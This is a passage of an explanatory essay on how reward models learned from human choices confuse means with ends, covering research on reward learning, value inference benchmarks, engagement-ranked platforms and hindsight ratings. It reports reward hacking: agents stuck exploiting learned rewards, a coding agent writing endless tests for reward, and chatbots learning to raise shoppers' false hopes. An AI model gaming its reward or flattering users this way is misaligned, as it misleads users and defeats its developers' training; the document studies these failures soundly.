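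Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploits only when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new system on it. During ordinary training, raters kept seeing clips of the latest behaviour and could mark down a system that had got stuck. This continuing feedback can correct errors whatever their cause, but only if raters can recognize the behaviour as bad from a short clip. For example, a system waiting at the top of a ladder for 1.7 seconds may look as if it is about to get the key.

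Reward models can also learn to reward something that merely accompanies an end. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons that a program made using the true reward. The models predicted between 93 and 98% of new comparisons correctly. But a simulated robot trained on one of these models to feed a patient succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In nearly all the examples, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model rewarded moving it further in the same direction, even behind the patient's head. A robot that gets stuck or behaves oddly is therefore not enough evidence that its reward model has confused means with ends.

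### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose fixing conflation by fitting the longer formula, which means learning both r and V from people's choices. V should account for what people expect after a clip ends, and r for what they care about within it. In their chess example, V can explain why a person chooses to capture the queen, so the capture itself needs no reward.

They justify the method with two axioms. One is that some reward function ranks all possible futures as the person does. The other is that she has a fixed idea of how events unfold after a clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future she imagines following it. From these axioms they prove that at least one pair of functions r and V fits her choices, and that in every pair that fits, r ranks futures as she does.

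The proof holds even if a person's beliefs about the future are wrong. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One wrongly believed the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other, so she thought every corner was close to the goal. The two made different choices between clips, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. A method based on advantage would have attributed her mistake to her goals, because it assumes people know how the world works.

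The method needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal was worth 1 and every other square 0. That is a lot for 25 squares, but Marklund and Van Roy had made the task harder by leaving out all pairs of clips that ended in the same square. Learning was even slower when future value influenced people's choices more.

Pairs of clips with the same ending are the most useful, because the value of the final state cancels out and only the rewards along the way can explain the choice. For example, one clip might show a system going from the common state through the instrumental goal to the terminal goal, and the other might show it spending two steps at the instrumental goal before reaching the terminal goal. The rewards before the end are −1 in the first clip and −2 in the second. A person who chooses by the longer formula will prefer the first clip about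 73% of the time, and a developer can infer that staying at the instrumental goal is worse than staying in the common state. If the clips instead begin in the same state and last a single move, the reward cancels out and only the value of the final state can explain the choice.

Comparing clips with the same ending is a version of the counterfactual test, because it holds the consequences fixed. With such pairs, even a model trained with the standard formula would learn reward instead of value. But the endings have to match in every way that matters to the person.

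The longer formula is also fairly safe when people do not follow it. If they ignore the future, the method can learn a V of 0 everywhere and recover the correct reward. If they judge clips by the quality of the decisions and understand how the world works, the method learns the advantage, which still leads to the right behaviour. If they judge decisions from false beliefs, none of the three formulas is reliable.

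Marklund and Van Roy tested the method only on simulated people who chose exactly according to the formula. Their axioms assume that people expect the effects of any clip to wear off eventually, which is doubtful for a medical decision or a deleted archive. Also, r can describe the things a person cares about only if the system tracks them. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that people may assign reward according to their own mental picture of the situation, so a system would have to learn that picture as well as the rewards.

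Another approach is to change how people choose. *Learning Optimal Advantage* recommends research on getting people to follow whichever formula the developer plans to use, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) does this research. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The 2025 paper notes that the standard formula remains attractive because it makes learning a reward function simpler. A developer could ask raters to ignore the future, but this fails when they cannot imagine a choice without its consequences.

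### When people rate a whole answer

Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare complete answers to the same message. Knox and colleagues point out that the methods behind ChatGPT and several other chatbots treat each answer as a single action and train the chatbot to give the highest-scoring one, as if nothing came afterwards. It then hardly matters whether the score measures reward or value, because the chatbot cannot get stuck collecting the same score repeatedly. If raters prefer an answer because it will help the user later, choosing the highest-scoring answer serves that later goal.

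*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that researchers can derive the most common way of training language models from either the standard formula or the regret-based one. The three-state example is therefore a poor guide to chatbots that answer one message at a time.

Conflating means with ends can still cause two problems. The scores include raters' mistaken beliefs about what will help, and they may also reward a means where it no longer leads to the end. Suppose raters prefer code with many comments because these help other programmers maintain it. A user who will run a script once and delete it gains nothing from the comments, but a reward model that has learned to reward comments for their own sake will still score the commented version higher.

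The risk of getting stuck returns when developers add up scores over a long conversation or task. Suppose a reward model trained on people's comparisons of single steps scores each step a coding agent takes. People like to see an agent write a test that exposes a bug, because this usually comes before fixing it. The agent can write any number of such tests, but the task ends once it fixes the bug. The same two features made the three-state world dangerous. Comparisons of single steps also can't show how much people care about later steps relative to the present one. As Knox and colleagues note, any discount factor fits such data equally well under the standard formula, so the developer has to pick one, and the choice can change what the agent does.

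Other errors in a reward function also become more serious when agents plan over long tasks. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a fixed objective will do much worse than one that knows nothing about the world or about what people want. Their result covers any fixed objective that scores outcomes, including a reward function learned from people's choices. To prevent this, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Separating means from ends would remove one source of error in the objective but leave others.

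One of their conditions is that pursuing an objective unrelated to what people want would, on average, be much worse than acting without any information. This seems plausible for a system powerful enough to rearrange the world, but less so for one that can only answer questions. They also prove that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

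The three-state world is a small example of how competence can worsen the results of a faulty objective. A system that randomly chooses whether to move or stay earns a true reward of about 0.09 per step, roughly half the best possible, while one that perfectly maximizes the faulty reward function earns −1.

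## Tests on language models and online platforms

Most of the evidence against conflating intrinsic and instrumental values comes from small invented worlds. Researchers have also tested what language models infer from people's choices and what happens when online platforms pick content by clicks and time spent.

### Values and the features that go with them

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her options, even if she has to wait longer for an appointment, and all of them happen to practise family medicine. Her assistant might conclude that she wants doctors who explain things, or that she wants family doctors. The difference matters once she needs a heart specialist. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of conclusion language models draw.

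Each model saw a list of choices that an invented user had made between AI tools. In every choice, a "deep value" was paired with a "shallow" feature. For example, the user might always pick a tool that avoids harming people and uses formal language over one that puts justice first and uses informal language. The test question then swapped these pairings, and the model had to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice first. The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and from Schwartz's later theory of basic values.

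Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta picked the option with the user's value in only 30% of about 105,000 answers. Every model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Telling the models to choose based on the deeper value raised the figure to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

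The 30% result doesn't show that the models were wrong about the user, because the examples fit both explanations equally well. A model with no view about which explanation is more common should split its answers evenly. A model that goes by formality 70% of the time acts as if people usually choose software for its formality rather than its morals, which may well be true. More examples of the same kind could not correct this assumption, and 40 examples worked no better than a handful.

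The result with explicit instructions is more worrying, because the instructions told the models what to look for. The models accurately matched values to options when Ashkinaze and colleagues named the values, so the difficult part seems to be working out which value a series of choices has in common. People might find that hard too. Participants who knew which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, but this doesn't show how well they would have done from the examples alone.

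These results come from examples in a prompt, so they show what models assume by default. A reward model trained on thousands of choices may learn something different. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, and nobody seems to have published results for the models of 2026.

A second test suggests that reward models have a similar tendency even when they don't have to infer anything. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges. Each model received a profile of a user's values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, and of the style she likes, such as brief or warm answers. When one answer fitted the user's values and the other fitted her preferred style, the models chose the one in her preferred style about two times in three. They had no information about which mattered more to her,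 so this was not necessarily a mistake. But a religious user who likes short answers would more often get a short one at odds with her faith than a long one that respected it.

The models also had trouble finding the relevant part of a profile. With the full profile, which included about 200 statements of the user's values, the best model chose correctly at most 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, though the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right when given just those statements.

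The distinction between deep and shallow values differs from the one between intrinsic and instrumental values. Ashkinaze and colleagues follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and treat deep values as things that people, on reflection, want to want. Someone may enjoy formal language, a shallow preference, for its own sake, and may value security, which the benchmark lists as a deep value, only because it lets her get on with her life. An assistant that always looked for the deepest value behind a choice would wrongly assume that everyone who eats vegetables does so for their health, when some people just like them.

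The same design could test for intrinsic values, though. Researchers could show a model a long list of Alice's dinners in which she always picks vegetables, which are always the healthier option, then ask it to choose for her between deep-fried vegetables and a healthy ice cream. The sensible response would be to ask Alice, but the benchmark accepts only "Option A" or "Option B".

### Potato chips and salad

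Online platforms have far more data than a list of 40 choices, but most of it shows what people do, not why. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl in front of her. Her host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that somebody will take it away. The paper uses this example to explain how a platform can make its users worse off even when its only goal is to make them happy.

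In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. The forward-looking side decides whether to visit the platform. After each item she sees, it still wants more with probability q. But with probability p the item hooks her impulsive side, and she goes on to the next one whether she wants to or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Let v be the average value of an item to her while she still wants more, and W the value of whatever else she could be doing. On average, a visit is then worth

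(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

to her, and it lasts for

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items. In both formulas, the part with q covers the items she wants, and the part with p covers those she sees after she would rather have stopped.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, so she gains 1 from each item she wants and loses 1 on each item she doesn't. The table shows what happens when the platform improves its content and when it makes the content harder to stop consuming.

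| Content | q | p | Items she wants | Items she doesn't want | Length of visit | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot distinguish the last two rows. If it keeps increasing the content's moreishness, her visits grow to 10 items, at which point they are worth nothing to her. Beyond that, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit.

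This error differs from mistaking a means for an end. The guest doesn't eat the chips for the sake of something else, and she may not enjoy the last twenty. She is more like the smoker who craves cigarettes without liking them. An observer who treats every choice as a sign of an end will make both errors, but offering the guest another route to a further goal would not help, because she has no such goal.

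Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the user's real preferences are those of her forward-looking side. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need. It seems right in the chips example, but less obviously right for a man who plans to watch lectures every evening and always watches football instead.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected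 the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw the two sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Overall, users liked the ranking's choices slightly better than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, however, they rated the ranking's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets expressed much more anger than the recent ones (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37). Yet Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform.

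For political tweets, time spent and stated preferences gave opposite results. A user who lingers on an infuriating tweet may be reading compulsively. She may also want to know what the other side is doing, in which case reading the tweet is a means to that end. Or she may enjoy being angry more than she admits.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They kept the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see out of the twenty or so she had rated. These were less angry than the platform's choices and made readers happier. They were also less partisan, but almost entirely because users had rejected tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as in the platform's choices. The pool was very small, and the platform had picked about half of it for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

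Agan and others found that Facebook users were shown more posts from their own racial or religious group when posts were ranked by engagement than when they were ranked by stated preference. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, whereas some other biases are automatic. If so, asking people what they want removes the preferences they would disown but keeps the ones they endorse, including some that other people object to.

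### The case for engagement data

Clicks and time spent can still be useful measures. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer visits mean happier users if the platform is improving its content and nothing in that content appeals to users' impulsive side. Changes that make content harder to stop consuming can also make it better. In that case, engagement is a good guide to users' happiness up to a point, after which it becomes misleading.

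Engagement data are also abundant, while few users answer surveys or press a button to reject a recommendation. People's behavior is less influenced than their survey answers by the wish to look good.

Since the forward-looking side decides whether to visit, a platform could learn more from whether people come back than from how long they stay. Milli and colleagues describe a recommender system that uses the times at which users return to estimate how much they valued earlier visits. They also describe a method that counts passive engagement only as far as it predicts what users say they want. Return visits still don't show whether a person values a site for itself or as a means to something else, since she may return every day to a site that she uses only to find work.

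Field experiments suggest that ranking algorithms have milder effects than the Twitter audit might imply. Guess and others (2023) found that the rankings on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other party over periods of up to three months. Such experiments can't show whether rankings change what everyone writes, because participants still see posts by people who are used to the old ranking. They also measure political attitudes, so they don't show whether the rankings gave users what they wanted.

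Other experiments examined that question more closely by getting people to stop using social media. Kleinberg and colleagues report that those who stopped did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This would make sense if people had been using the platforms on impulse, but also if they had been using them for reasons other than happiness, such as keeping up with old friends.

### Rating advice once the results are in

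A shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot for advice. The chatbot tells her that a particular model has it, so she buys that model and rates the chatbot highly. The television turns out not to have 8K. If developers train the chatbot on ratings like hers, it will learn to raise customers' hopes.

Developers could collect ratings later, as in the month-long trial of companion chatbots, but waiting for real results takes time and can expose people to harm. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the results instead. A language model played the customer, decided what to buy, learned whether the product met its requirement, and only then compared the advice it had received from two chatbots. The researchers trained small chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons, and trained others on comparisons made before the customer knew the result.

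They scored each purchase on what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. As training on immediate ratings went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied while their true utility fell below 0, so they would have done better to buy nothing.

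Then 200 people shopped with the chatbots in an online study. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
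| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they saw what they had bought. The method works because the simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, making the customer more optimistic improves the chatbot's rating only if it changes what she buys. An inaccurate simulation could still train the chatbot to give bad advice, and Liang and colleagues expect simple simulations to work poorly for decisions whose effects unfold over many stages.

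Hindsight corrected the shoppers' false beliefs about a means, whether a television had 8K resolution, but it could not reveal their ends because the researchers had assigned each person a requirement and treated meeting it as the goal. A real shopper may want 8K only because she expects a sharper picture. If she can't see the difference on a small screen across the room, a truthful chatbot that found her the cheapest 8K television would score a perfect 1 and still waste her money. Simulating the next month of viewing would catch this mistake, but the sharper picture might itself be a means to something else, such as impressing a relative.

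A rating made in hindsight also combines intrinsic and instrumental value. Alice's vegetables came to 5 in total whether she liked them or ate them for her health, so if her health improves as expected, she will rate them 5 in either case. If they do nothing for her health, she will still rate them 5 if she likes them, but −1 if she ate them for her health, because only the taste is left to rate.

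Developers who simulate results could therefore apply the counterfactual test, by showing people the same advice with and without a particular consequence.

People may also rate a decision on more than its result. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people compare what happened with what might have happened, and often prefer a decision that would have worked out well in most circumstances to a riskier one that happened to succeed. A customer whose chatbot correctly guessed that a television had 8K resolution might still give the chatbot a lower rating for guessing. Her rating is useful for training careful advisers, but it is a less direct measure of how much she values the television.

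### Matching the remedy to the error

Suppose a woman watches cooking videos every evening and her assistant is deciding whether to find her more. She might be watching for several reasons other than enjoyment, and each needs a different check.

| Why she watches | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| She likes the presenter and doesn't care about cooking | Offer her the same presenter on another subject, and cooking videos by someone else |
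| She finds it hard to stop | Ask her, when she isn't watching, whether she wants more of them |
| She wrongly believes that they are improving her cooking | Show her how her cooking has changed, then ask again |
| They are improving her cooking, which is all she wants from them | Offer her a cooking class that would work as well |

None of these checks can replace the others. If the viewer watches cooking videos to improve her cooking, she will say she wants more of them whether or not they help, and if they do help, she will say the same in hindsight. Only offering her a cooking class instead shows that she would happily give the videos up. A developer who separates reward from value when fitting a reward model makes the same kind of correction, but this separation won't help with compulsive viewing, because the model would have to explain her extra hour of videos by something she wants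 or expects.

The checks also differ in how much time and effort they take. An assistant can vary the presenter without troubling her and can ask her a question in a few seconds, but finding out whether her cooking has improved takes weeks. It would make sense to start with a likely reason that is easy to rule out.

### Whether there is an end behind the proxy

Calling clicks or ratings a proxy implies that they stand in for something. In their proof about fixed objectives, Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer has a true reward function, unknown to the system, that scores every outcome between −1 and 1. On this assumption, a reward model learned from people's choices approximates that function. One might object that people have no such function. Alice, for example, may have no settled view about vegetables until someone asks her.

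Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* criticizes the practice of maximizing proxies, though its title sounds like this objection. Neth accepts that some states of the world are better than others and asks when pursuing a simplified measure makes things worse. In one of his examples, happiness, x, and beauty, y, are the only things that matter. They count equally, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. A world with 3 of each has a total value of 6. A planner who can measure only happiness will push it to about 4.25 and let beauty fall to 0, so the total drops to about 4.25.

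If the world had started with only 2 of each, the planner would have raised the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore proposes that maximizing a proxy eventually does harm when something the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum and losing it completely would leave things worse than they are now. For a platform that maximizes viewing time, users' sleep would probably meet this condition.

This condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and the ranking can have gaps. So Neth's argument partly answers the objection, although it wasn't meant to. An assistant can make Alice's life worse by serving only vegetables, even if she has no exact score for every possible dinner.

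The evidence that some preferences don't exist until someone asks is harder to answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates genuine preferences from three other things that ratings can contain. Some raters have no preference, and may give 10 to one answer and 100 to another for no plausible reason. Some misunderstand the task and give high scores to answers that failed. Others construct a preference on the spot, which depends on how they happen to see the question. For example, when asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, a chatbot replied that it had no strong opinion. The reply received scores of 87 and 54, both defensible because it can be seen as balanced or evasive.

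The paper recommends that developers discard ratings with no preference behind them, fix the questions that people misunderstand, and take more care over how they elicit constructed preferences. But even a careful method, such as a long interview, can help people construct a value as well as report one. The chatbot interviews behind the moral graph may have done some of both.

An assistant can at least check whether a preference is stable by asking about it again in different words. If Alice prefers the vegetables to the ice cream when the menu calls the vegetables "healthy", but prefers the ice cream when it calls the vegetables "low in fat", she may have no preference between the two, and the assistant should stop looking for one. If she gives the same answer each time, the assistant can use it tonight, even if she would have answered differently ten years ago, because an end can be recent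 or temporary.

Measurement can also change what people want. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *value capture*, quotes the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's worry that we "buy our values off the rack" when we let a ready-made measure replace our continuing effort to work out what we value. For example, a woman might buy a step-counting watch because she wants to be healthier. A year later, she might be walking round the kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps, and she would keep doing it even if her doctor told her it made no difference to her health.

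By the counterfactual test, she now values the number of steps for its own sake. An assistant that recorded this would be right, but if it had suggested the target, it would have helped create the preference it found. Before helping her reach 10,000 steps, it could remind her why she bought the watch and ask whether she would be glad to stop caring about the number.
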